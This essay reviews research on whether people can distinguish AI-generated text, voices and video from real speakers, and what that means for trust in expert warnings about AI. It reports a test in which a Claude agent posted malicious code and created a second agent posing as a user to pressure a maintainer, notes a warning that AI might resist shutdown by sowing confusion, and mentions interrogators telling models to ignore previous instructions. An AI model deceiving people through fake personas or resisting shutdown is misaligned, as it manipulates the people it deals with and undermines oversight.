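# Public trust in expert warnings when synthetic speakers cannot be told from humans

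## Why a warning's credibility depends on who gives it

A synthetic speaker is AI-generated text, voice or video that somebody presents as the words of a person, who may be real or invented. The best-known form is the deepfake, which is audio, an image or video that AI has generated or altered to pass as a genuine recording. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) traces the word to November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate videos made by swapping faces. People may believe such material, and listeners who know convincing fakes exist may also start to doubt genuine speakers. Experts who warn of dangers may have more to lose from this than most people, because their audiences usually cannot check what they say and have to go by who is saying it.

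On 9 November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto by telling the audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". The journalist Wells (2026) writes in *Driverless* that Christiano meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people have about as much chance of stopping them as a private citizen has of stopping the US military. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the lectures, added that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Anyone can watch the recording on the organisers' page, the AI Safety Foundation's *AI alignment* (2026).

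A person who comes across that video has almost no way to check the warning. They would need a working knowledge of how companies train and test AI models, access to results that the companies may not publish, and the judgement to weigh a forecast about something that has never happened. They can, however, consider who is speaking. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, noted that Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI serve human interests, previously led alignment research at OpenAI, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A viewer who knows this has some reason to take the warning seriously, but would have very little if it came from an anonymous account.

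In fake clips that circulated in the autumn of 2025, the physicists Michio Kaku and Brian Cox appeared to confirm that the comet 3I/ATLAS was an alien spacecraft and that NASA was hiding the fact. The clips were convincing enough to fool thousands of people, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI the Real Threat?* A post on Kaku's website, *KAKU ON COMET 3I/ATLAS* (2025), then directed visitors to a real television interview with his actual assessment. The fake clips and the real interview looked much the same to viewers, since both showed a known scientist speaking plainly to the camera about something they could not investigate.

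### Testimony and dependence on experts

Philosophers use the word testimony for anything one person tells another, in or out of court. Most of what people know about risk reaches them this way. Few smokers have examined the studies that link cigarettes to lung cancer, and few people who live near a nuclear power station have examined its safety record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the basic puzzle, called the Vulnerability Problem, of why a hearer should take a speaker's word at all when the speaker could lie, be wrong, or express things badly.

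In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) gives an influential argument that a layperson can rationally believe an expert's claim without having the evidence for it. The layperson has not done the research, could not do it without long training and perhaps not even then, cannot judge the quality of the expert's evidence, and may not understand it. Hardwig argues that the belief can still be rational if the layperson has good grounds for thinking that the expert has good grounds. Those grounds are knowledge about the expert, namely that the expert has carried out the sustained inquiry the question demands. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, which Hardwig finds absurd because people would then become less rational as their society learned more.

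Hardwig goes further and holds that B's reasons for trusting A are no evidence for the claim itself. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects that part and keeps the rest. The dispute matters little for warnings. Hardwig expected the objection and replied that most of the argument survives if one grants only that B's reasons depend on A's. That dependence makes a warning fragile, because B has no other support for the belief if B is wrong about A.

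On Hardwig's account, B can only partly escape dependence on A by checking. A layperson who asks good questions will catch the more obvious quacks and phonies, but would need to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion about a doctor. B can ask other experts about A, as patients do when they ask one physician to recommend another, but B then depends on those experts too. Experts are in the same position outside their own specialty, and often within it. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was obtained.

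B may also refuse to defer on the grounds that A has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is protecting colleagues. Hardwig observes that such charges do more damage in front of a lay audience than among peers, who can test A's arguments and will detect a colleague's bias. If B cannot find out who the experts are, B cannot rationally defer to them.

To believe an expert's statement is to believe that the expert made it, is competent, and is honest. Hardwig discusses competence and honesty at length, but in the examples (a family doctor, a garage attendant, a political science department that one can walk into and question) takes for granted that the expert made the statement, as was reasonable in 1985. Philosophers have only recently begun to fill this gap. Álvarez (2026), in *Saber cómo*, treats the ability to tell an expert's testimony from the output of a generative AI system as a separate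 skill that the philosophical literature has not examined in detail.

The viewer's confidence in each of the three beliefs should be multiplied. Suppose a viewer is certain that the person in the video is Christiano, 90% confident that Christiano is competent, and 90% confident, given competence, that Christiano is honest. The viewer should then be 81% confident of hearing a competent and honest expert. If confidence in the identity falls to 60% and the other two values stay the same, the result falls to about 49%. These numbers are invented, but whatever the values, the product can never exceed its smallest factor, so even a perfect reputation cannot make up for doubt about whether the expert is the one speaking.

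### Four doubts about a speaker

"Is it real?" can mean at least four things, and a speaker can pass on one count and fail on another.

Knowing whether a speaker is human only partly helps a viewer judge a warning. An expert who has lost their voice may have software read out a text they wrote, and the warning is still theirs. A skilled human mimic can also use an expert's voice to give a warning that no one with the relevant knowledge has made. Whether the speaker is human matters mainly because much synthetic speech makes claims that no one has investigated well enough to make them worth believing.

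A viewer may doubt whether the speaker is the named person. *Impersonation* is the use of a synthetic speaker that poses as a real, named person, and public experts are frequent targets. The office of John Mearsheimer, an international relations scholar at the University of Chicago, identified 43 YouTube channels carrying fabricated videos of him, according to a news agency report carried by eNCA (2026). Maldita.es' *A network of 15 YouTube channels with over 200 deepfakes* (2026) describes a Spanish-language network in which only some channels carried the platform's label for altered or synthetic content. Some impersonations give warnings. The publication Indicator found videos, viewed more than a million times, in which a synthetic Jack Smith, the former US special counsel, warned of legal peril for Donald Trump and his allies.

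A viewer may doubt whether the speaker is an expert at all. An *invented expert* is a synthetic speaker with a false name and false credentials. Impersonation exploits a reputation that somebody earned, and that somebody can object, as Kaku and Mearsheimer did. Nobody exists to disown an invented expert. Researchers have paid this form less attention, at least under the heading of deepfakes. Liu and colleagues used a language model to sort the definitions in 659 academic papers and found that 95.3% covered the transfer of one identity onto another, while 5.9% covered people who are wholly made up. (A paper could count under both.)

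Finally, a viewer may doubt how many people are speaking. An audience meets *multiplied speakers* when one source presents itself as several independent ones. Agreement among independent experts is a good reason for a layperson to believe something, but ten speakers reading from one script provide no more evidence than one. Christiano gave an example in Toronto, from a test of Anthropic's Claude model by the UK AI Security Institute. As Field reports it, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and the project's maintainer resisted. The agent then created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable. The pressure came from there seeming to be two speakers, neither of whom had to claim any expertise.

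### What "indistinguishable" means

People often say that synthetic speakers are now indistinguishable from real ones. The claim has no definite meaning until one says for whom, in what medium and in how much time. A precise version runs as follows. A set of synthetic items is indistinguishable from a set of genuine ones, for a given observer, in a given medium and within a given time, if the observer is exactly as likely to call a synthetic item fake as to call a genuine item fake. In symbols:

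P("fake" | synthetic) = P("fake" | genuine)

Whether people can recognize a synthetic speaker depends partly on what they already know. Tangermann's *Someone Used AI to Make a Fake Avi Loeb on YouTube* describes a channel that used AI tools to clone the Harvard astronomer's face and voice. According to IBTimes UK's *YouTube Takes Down AI-Generated 3I/ATLAS Channel To Fight Misinformation*, Loeb wrote that the videos were obviously fake to fans, because the clock in the background never moved and the face lacked a recent injury. Yet one of the videos ended up in a report about Loeb's research. The medium also matters, because a phone call hides the clock and the face, and text hides the voice too. Time matters as well, since a viewer who scrolls past in four seconds will miss what a viewer who replays the clip may catch.

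The definition also assumes an unaided observer, who can judge only from the item itself. When Full Fact contacted Duncan Selbie, a former head of Public Health England, for *Revealed*, he called a fake video of himself "an amazing imitation". Contacting him was enough to expose the fake. Deepfakes also vary in quality. The same investigation found a crude fake of the Russian economist Natalia Zubarevich that gave her both an American and a British accent.

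### How researchers measure detection

In a typical experiment, researchers show people a mix of real and fake items and ask which is which. The table gives invented results for four viewers who each judged 100 real and 100 fake clips.

| Viewer | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | Detection accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, balanced | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.0 | none |
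| Skilled, trusting | 50 | 15 | 67.5% | 1.0 | towards "real" |
| Unskilled, trusting | 20 | 20 | 50% | 0 | towards "real" |
| Unskilled, suspicious | 80 | 80 | 50% | 0 | towards "fake" |

*Detection accuracy* is the share of all items, real and fake, that a viewer classifies correctly. When the two kinds are equally common, guessing gives 50%. *Response bias* is a tendency to favour one answer whatever the item is. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a viewer separates real from fake once bias is set aside. To compute it, researchers take the rate at which the viewer calls fakes fake and the rate at which the viewer calls real clips fake, convert each into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and subtract:

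d′ = z(fakes called fake) − z(real clips called fake)

For the balanced viewer, 70% converts to 0.52 and 30% to −0.52, so d′ is about 1.0. The condition for indistinguishability given above is a d′ of zero.

The suspicious viewer in the bottom row catches 80% of the fakes, more than anyone else in the table, but also rejects 80% of the genuine clips, and so has no ability to tell them apart. The share of fakes caught can therefore be misleading on its own. A campaign that taught the public to be more suspicious could raise that share without improving anyone's judgement, and people would reject more genuine speakers.

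Experiments usually show real and fake items in equal numbers, unlike ordinary life. The *base rate* is the share of items of a given kind that are synthetic. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 clips in a feed are fake. The balanced viewer will correctly flag 14 of them and wrongly flag 294 of the 980 real ones, so fewer than one in twenty flagged clips will be fake. Someone who believed every clip was real would be right 98% of the time. If half the clips were fake, 70% of those the balanced viewer flagged would be fake. Base rates for particular kinds of content are hard to find. The digital forensics specialist Hany Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, but that figure covers far more than scientists giving warnings, for whom the rate could be much higher or lower.

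### The argument to be tested

These distinctions make it possible to state with some care a worry that people usually put loosely. It has six premises.

1. People cannot tell synthetic speakers from real ones unaided.
2. Knowing this gives them reason to trust an apparent speaker less.
3. Interested parties exploit that doubt, and audiences do become more doubtful.
4. Expert warnings depend on the speaker's identity, and so suffer more than most speech.
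5. Calls for AI oversight, meaning demands that governments or other outside bodies supervise the development of AI, are warnings of this kind.
6. No available authentication (any procedure that ties a statement to the person or body that made it) repairs the damage.

If all six hold, calls for AI oversight will lose credibility whether or not they are sound, and will keep losing it as long as synthetic speakers remain common.

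Premise 2 is about whether people have good reason to doubt, which can be examined with probability theory. Premise 3 is about whether they do doubt, which has to be studied with experiments and surveys. The two are easy to confuse. A cybersecurity expert who works with political campaigns covered both at once in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*, saying, "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything." But audiences might have good reason to doubt and still trust, or might doubt far more than the evidence warrants. Premise 3 also involves people who benefit from doubt, such as a politician who dismisses a genuine recording as a deepfake. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. Christiano would include AI systems among those who benefit. Gibbs reported the researcher saying in Toronto that a system resisting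 a government shutdown could "create confusion about what is happening".

The reasoning behind premise 4 comes from Hardwig's account of deference. A reader who can follow the steps of a mathematical proof can judge it without considering who wrote it. A layperson can check much less of a forecast of future danger, so its credibility depends more on who makes it. Premise 4 is also comparative. If it is false, warnings might still lose credibility, but no more than weather reports or film reviews do. Premise 6 is the easiest of the six to refute, because one method that worked and that audiences actually used would disprove it.

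## How well people recognise AI-written text

Text gives people fewer cues than a voice or a face, and they judge it less accurately. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated content from human work, and drew 34 accuracy estimates from them. All three estimates for voices were reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. So were three of the seven for images, but only two of the 24 for text.

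That looks like strong support for premise 1, at least for text, but part of it comes from the way Ramos counted. Ramos put a 95% confidence interval around each estimate (roughly, the range of true values that the data do not rule out) and looked for intervals that lay wholly above 50%. The width of the intervals depended on the number of readers, not on the number of judgements they made. A study in which 20 people judged 40 texts apiece therefore counts as 20 observations, not 800. With n readers, average accuracy has to exceed about

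50% + 98%/√n

to clear the bar. That is 54% for 600 readers, 72% for 20 and 85% for eight. For two readers it is more than 100%, so no result could have passed. Two poetry critics who both picked out the AI poem are among the failures for this reason.

The five text studies with more than 100 readers are a better guide because they were large enough to detect even modest skill. In four of them, readers did no better than chance: consumers judging restaurant reviews (53%), students and other adults judging social media accounts, crowdworkers judging mixed texts, and medical students and physicians judging exam questions. In the fifth, a Hungarian study, 576 readers correctly identified the author as human or AI for 66% of short narratives. Most readers are therefore close to guessing, though the count of two in 24 overstates how one-sided the evidence is.

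Ramos searched only one database, Scopus, and screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 records in order of relevance. The studies differed too much for Ramos to combine them into a single figure.

### Why intuition misleads readers

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) showed 4,600 people self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. Language models from before ChatGPT had written some of them. In the three main experiments, people identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time. They did no better when they were paid for correct answers or told after each answer whether they had been right.

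Participants agreed with one another more often than chance would allow, so they must have shared some rules of thumb, most of which were bad. They took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although these were no more typical of the human texts. They leaned towards "AI" when they saw grammatical mistakes, which were more common in human writing. Nonsense and repetition were useful cues. A rule that used only those two would have been right 59% of the time, but participants gave more weight to worse cues.

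To exploit these bad rules, Jakesch and colleagues then trained software to predict which texts people would take for human, and used it to select AI texts. Readers judged 66% of the selected texts to be human, compared with 52% of the texts people had written. Current models probably produce less nonsense and repetition, so these cues, which worked then, may be of little use now. People have continued to see informal language as a sign of human writing, and this belief misled them in several of the later studies below.

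### Readers who work with AI prose

The best evidence that some people can recognise AI text comes from a study outside Ramos's 30, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers paid freelancers to read articles from American newspapers and magazines, mixed with an equal number of AI articles under the same headlines. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.1, but were confident in their answers. Five others, who often used language models for tasks such as editing and copywriting, flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones, a d′ above 3.

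Those five went on to judge 300 articles in all, without training or feedback, and their majority vote was wrong about one. This is a remarkable result, but it belongs to the panel. Individually, the five were right about 79% to 96% of the articles. If five people are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be right 99% of the time. The mistakes were partly unrelated here because the readers looked for different things. One noticed that AI articles kept using the names Emily and Sarah, while another listened for quotations that no one would say aloud. (Their average accuracy of about 91% would still have failed Ramos's test, which requires 94% from five readers.)

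Russell and colleagues found that paraphrasing the AI articles barely changed how well the panel detected them. They then asked the readers to write down the clues they relied on, compiled these into a guidebook, and instructed OpenAI's o1-Pro model to write articles that avoided them. The panel's majority vote was right about all 60 articles in that round. One reader, however, took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and caught only 17% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones. Because a model also wrote the disguised articles, the experiments don't show how well the panel would have detected AI drafts that a competent person had rewritten by hand.

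It is unclear whether the result holds for newer models. The AI articles came from models released in 2024, and familiarity with a model seems to matter for some readers. One of the five, who had never used Anthropic's Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles as AI-written in the round that featured it, after flagging none in the first round. Three others who were new to Claude had no such trouble. A similar panel could probably still beat chance by a wide margin, but it is less likely that it would miss only one article in 300. The five readers were freelancers whom the researchers chose for their experience with AI prose, so they are not a typical audience for a public warning.

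### Specialists reading in their own field

Knowledge of the subject matters more for warnings than experience with AI prose does, since an invented expert has to sound like a member of a profession, and one might expect real members to notice a fake. Ramos's review includes several relevant studies. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the number of readers.

| Readers | Text | Number | Result | Accuracy needed to clear Ramos's bar |
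|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lecturers | Excerpts in the style of German theses | 63 | Recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones | 62% |
| Psychologists and psychotherapists | Answers to newspaper readers' mental-health questions | 45 | No better than chance | 65% |
| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | Full research manuscripts in their specialty | 20 | 54% correct | 72% |
| Medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 17 | 56% correct | 74% |
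| Radiologist, residents, GP and orthopaedic surgeon | Reports on spine scans | 5 | 78% correct | 94% |
| Admissions raters in physical therapy | Personal statements | 2 | 97% and 99% correct | Out of reach |

The lecturers had some ability to recognise AI-written text, with a d′ of about 0.5, but not enough to justify accusing a student. The surgeons' result is more striking because they had about 2,500 words to read, on their own subject. Eight experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery also struggled to tell generated abstracts from real ones. The two admissions raters show that near-perfect detection is possible, but two people reading one kind of statement are weak grounds for expecting it elsewhere. Ramos puts average accuracy across the application statements and academic texts at 58%, weighted by the number of readers.

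In several of these studies, the evaluators also thought the AI documents were better than the human ones. Fluent professional prose used to be some evidence that the writer had spent years in the profession, but it is now very weak evidence.

Subject knowledge does little to help readers recognise a synthetic author, but it makes specialists less dependent on knowing who wrote a text. A surgeon who cannot tell who wrote a manuscript can still check whether the methods make sense and the results are plausible, and Ramos argues that readers should judge scientific work this way regardless of its author. Laypeople cannot judge a warning about a technical danger this way, for the reasons Hardwig gave, so they have the greatest need to know who wrote it.

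### Telling a chat partner from a person

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, people can question a suspected machine, which readers of finished text cannot do. Jones and Bergen have run several versions of the test. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 50% of chats, against 66% for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the figures were 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. Participants in both studies talked to one partner at a time and had no other partner to compare it with.

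Jones and Bergen (2026) used Turing's stricter design in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. An interrogator chatted for five minutes with two partners on a split screen, knowing that one was human and the other a machine, and then had to pick the human. Undergraduates and paid online participants played 1,023 games. Some models were given background information about the game and told only to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

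Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human in 73% of its games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 with the same persona in 56%. They picked GPT-4.5 without the persona in only 36%. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%, so most of them were making a real effort. In a later round of 15-minute games with 205 new participants, interrogators picked GPT-5 with the persona 59% of the time.

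If interrogators had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from real people, they would have judged it to be the human about 50% of the time. They did so 73% of the time, which means they could distinguish the two to some extent but usually mistook the model for the human. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and a model can fit their idea of a human better than a real person does. Jakesch's selected texts similarly seemed more human than human writing.

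Most interrogators made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, which worked badly. The most accurate ones typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore all previous text. Few people tried these methods, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway.

Knowledge of language models did not help either, although it had been associated with better detection in the 2023 test. This does not necessarily contradict Russell's findings, because the exit survey measured general chatbot use rather than regular editing of AI prose. The game also limited messages to 300 characters, which left little room for the formulaic structure and stock vocabulary that Russell's readers spotted in whole articles.

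A test in Finland used a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 judges question the model and another participant in Finnish. The researchers expected the model to fail because it had seen less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. After 30 to 100 minutes of questioning, 17 judges gave a correct final verdict, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few verdicts, the true rate of correct ones could still be as high as two in three.

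The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. In 23 exchanges they cited colloquial language as proof that their partner was human, but they were right in only two of them. Most people who registered for the study used language models at least monthly, but many evidently still believed that AI writes stiffly.

The Finnish test also weakens a reassuring suggestion Bergen made earlier in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that models can act human but may be less able to work out for themselves what acting human requires. The researchers in Finland described the experiment to the model and asked it to write its own instructions. Its instructions called for incomplete sentences, small hesitations and occasional forgetfulness, and it passed the test using them.

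People have done better in other tests. In a study described in Norwegian SciTech News' *Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people* (2025), participants tried to tell transcripts of real phone conversations from ones simulated by GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models. The models mostly failed to fool them, partly because they copied the other speaker's wording too much. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues put 17 people and 19 models into three-minute anonymous group chats of four, and found that participants only sometimes mistook the models for humans. They also describe an earlier online game in which more than 1.5 million players recognised bots 60% of the time. Performance depends heavily on the model and its instructions, so these results are a poor guide to what a determined deceiver could achieve.

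The model did not imitate a specific person in any of these tests. Doing so is harder, at least in front of people who know that person. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro an autobiography and ten years of private messages from one co-author, then had it chat with that co-author's friends and colleagues. When the other chat partner was the real co-author, they picked the co-author in 13 of 20 rounds. When it was a human friend imitating the co-author, they picked the AI over the friend in seven of ten. Both results are consistent with guessing, and the model was already old.

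Wellyanto and colleagues describe another experiment, in which AI imitations of a person failed to fool the person's acquaintances but did far better with strangers. This experiment is more relevant to public experts, because almost everyone who reads a public warning is a stranger to the expert who gave it.

### Noticing without a reason to look

The participants in nearly all of this research knew that some of what they saw was synthetic. Someone who reads an expert warning online usually isn't told that it might be. Detection is *prompted* when people have been told that text may be synthetic and *spontaneous* when they haven't.

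A study by Kober and colleagues, one of the two text results that met Ramos's standard, directly compares people with and without advance notice that an AI might be involved. Women chatted with virtual avatars controlled by either an AI or a human experimenter. Those without notice identified their partner correctly 52% of the time, compared with 85% for those with notice. The study had only 21 participants, and by Ramos's method the intervals overlap slightly, running from about 32% to 71% without notice and from about 65% to 95% with it. Still, the difference is large and its direction is plausible.

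Telling people that they may be talking to an AI is not enough for them to recognise it. Every interrogator in Jones and Bergen's test knew an AI was taking part, yet most judged GPT-4.5 to be the human when it was given a persona. The warning probably helps most when the AI is less well disguised. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 was correctly identified as the AI in 64% of its games.

People rarely seem to suspect unprompted that they are talking to an AI, even in long and personal conversations. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* describes an experiment in which 322 people believed they were chatting with another person, while half of them were talking to a character generated by Google's PaLM 2, a model from 2023. Kleinert (2026) reports in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* that in emotional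 conversations, people felt closer to the AI than to a real partner, provided they thought it was human. This would be unlikely if many of them had realised it was an AI. Laboratory accuracy therefore probably overstates how often people notice synthetic text in ordinary life, where they also have no human version to compare it with.

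## How well people recognise synthetic voices and video

Ramos found that voices were the only medium in which people consistently did better than guessing. Listeners can use pitch, rhythm, accent and breath as well as the words, and viewers can also check whether the face moves naturally. These extra cues helped people a lot with older fakes, but they help less with many recent ones and hardly at all with short, clean samples of a cloned voice.

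### Cloned voices

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated phone call in which President Biden appeared to tell them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the *voice clone*, synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice, with a tool from ElevenLabs. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used the same company's instant cloning service to copy the voices of 220 Americans and tested 604 listeners in two ways.

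Of these listeners, 304 heard pairs of short clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for real clips of two people with similar voices, so listeners were not just answering "same person" every time. The test resembles hearing an expert speak once and later hearing an impersonation.

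The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, so the paper's headline figure of about 60% describes only the clones. Their sensitivity (d′) across both kinds was about 0.7, which is modest but clearly above zero.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that listeners could barely tell cloned voices from human ones. They played 50 British listeners one sentence from each of 40 human voices and 40 ElevenLabs clones. The listeners judged 62% of the human voices and 58% of the clones to be human, for a d′ of 0.10, where 0 means no ability to tell them apart. Another 50 people heard the same clips mixed with synthetic voices that did not imitate a specific person. They judged 72% of the human voices and 70%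 of the clones to be human, for a d′ of 0.13.

The range of true values that fit the data runs from about 0.03 to 0.23 for the group that scored 0.13, and from about −0.02 to 0.22 for the group that scored 0.10. These ranges are nearly the same, but the second just includes zero, so only the score of 0.13 was significantly above zero by the usual statistical test. This does not show that only one group could hear a difference.

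"Not significantly above chance" means only that the data do not rule out guessing. "At chance" is a much stronger claim, that people are guessing or so close to it that the difference doesn't matter. By Ramos's method, guessing could not be ruled out even for two raters who were almost always right. Lavan's results, however, come close to supporting the stronger claim, because the ranges are narrow and even a d′ of 0.23 would mean being right only about 55% of the time.

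Barrington's listeners did better than Lavan's, although both teams used the same cloning service. One likely reason is that Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from every clip, human and synthetic, and replaced clones that had audible flaws. They also gave the service about four minutes of each voice, while Barrington and colleagues gave it two recorded answers. A careful impersonator would prepare a clone just as thoroughly, but nobody cleans up the genuine recordings that an audience compares it with. Barrington's listeners were also more accurate with longer clips and with unscripted speech. The clips averaged about five seconds, so people might do better with a ten-minute interview.

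### Whether listeners are getting worse

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 players judged whether English clips were real or fake. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. Compared with a similar game from 2021, the share of fakes that players caught barely changed, from 73% to 71%, but the share of real clips they accepted as real fell from 73% to 64%. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have become more sceptical of real speech.

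Their figures fit a different reading better. Calculated from both rates, d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, so players did become worse at separating real from fake. The share of fakes they caught didn't reflect this decline because they had also become more willing to say "fake". The most convincing fakes came from commercial services, and players caught only 61% of those.

It is also unclear whether people have come to distrust recordings in general. The real clips came from different collections in the two games, and people chose to play. Lavan's experiments suggest that better fakes alone can make people doubt real voices. Listeners called the same 40 human recordings human 81% of the time when the fakes in the test were voices that imitated nobody, and 62% of the time when the fakes were clones.

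The most dramatic result came from a much smaller study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), in which 22 listeners correctly told AI voices from human ones only 37.5% of the time. They heard the openings of 16 scam phone calls, such as a false alert from a bank. Two American men and two synthetic voices read the same scripts, in calm and urgent versions. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

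The paper also reports a d′ near zero, which is hard to reconcile with that accuracy. A listener with no bias towards either answer who is right 37.5% of the time has a d′ of about −0.6. A negative value means that listeners heard a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotional expression, and the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for humans and machines. A person reading out a scripted "um" may not sound very natural. But the experiment used only four voices, so the result could easily come from their peculiarities. It is reasonable evidence that people use bad cues, but it only weakly supports the claim that they generally do worse than guessing.

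### Faces and older deepfake video

Until recently, most deepfake videos were real recordings in which software had replaced a person's face or changed the lips to match new words, and people could often recognise them. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), by Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, reports five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, mostly on speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. In one experiment, 501 people judged 32 speeches, half of them fabricated, in different formats. They were right 57% of the time from a transcript, 64% from silent video, 81% from audio and 86% from video with sound. A further 41,313 people who found the test online were right 43% of the time from transcripts and more than 80% of the time from video with sound.

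People therefore relied mainly on how the politicians spoke, and the words alone were little help. The advantage of hearing them speak was already shrinking by the next experiment, in which participants caught 83% of the fakes when an actor imitated the president's voice but 72% when software generated it. The 86% is probably close to the best people could do at the time, because most participants would have known both voices well, and the researchers told them that half the speeches were fake and gave them feedback after each answer.

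Fakes of unfamiliar people are harder to recognise. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* describes two experiments from *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). About 2,200 students rated 200 faces and could not tell photographs of real people from software-generated faces. An invented expert usually needs a profile picture, and this evidence suggests that people will not recognise the picture as fake.

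About 1,900 people then rated short videos of a person discussing a topic, and were right 63% of the time. They did better than guessing, as they labelled 50% of the deepfakes as fake but only 25% of the genuine videos. This gives a d′ of about 0.7, the same as for Barrington's clones. The paper appeared in January 2026, but its deepfakes came from tools and collections that date from about 2020.

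### The video generators of 2025 and 2026

Current video generators can produce an entire scene from a written description or a still image. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 on the format that matters most for expert warnings, a single person addressing a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent five-second clips in 232 sessions. The researchers estimate that about 118 people took part.

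Viewers could still tell fake from real to some extent, despite the paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". The 52.6% human accuracy given in its abstract is again the share of fakes caught, in this case AI-generated videos. Viewers called only 24% of the genuine clips fake, so their overall accuracy was about 64% and their d′ about 0.8.

The same viewers were better at spotting older fakes, which is more worrying. They caught 75% and 70% of the fakes in two earlier collections, made mostly by swapping or animating faces, with a d′ of about 1.3 and 1.1. They trusted the real clips in all three collections about equally, so a change in suspicion cannot explain why they caught fewer of the newer fakes. This is better evidence that fakes have become harder to recognise than any comparison between studies with different viewers and clips.

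The average also hides large differences between generators. The last column below gives d′, calculated from the figures that Shykula and colleagues report.

| Clips | Share that viewers called fake | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings | 24% | |
| Grok Imagine 1.0, from text | 77% | 1.4 |
| Wan 2.6, from text | 75% | 1.4 |
| Kling 3.0, from text | 58% | 0.9 |
| Wan 2.2, from text | 52% | 0.8 |
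| Veo 3.1, from text | 47% | 0.6 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, from a still image | 46% | 0.6 |
| LTX 2.3, from text | 45% | 0.6 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, from text | 43% | 0.5 |
| Wan 2.2, from a still image | 34% | 0.3 |
| LTX 2.3, from a still image | 25% | 0.0 |

When LTX 2.3 generated clips from a still image, viewers called them fake almost exactly as often as they called genuine clips fake. For these viewers and these silent five-second clips, that meets the definition of indistinguishable. With only 107 judgements, the true d′ could be as high as about 0.3, but viewers would still be very poor at telling the clips apart. An impersonator would also start from a still, since photographs of public experts are easy to find, and LTX 2.3 is openly available. The researchers did not test the four commercial systems (Grok Imagine, Wan 2.6, Kling and Veo) with stills, so the results from text prompts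 may understate how well those systems could imitate a real person.

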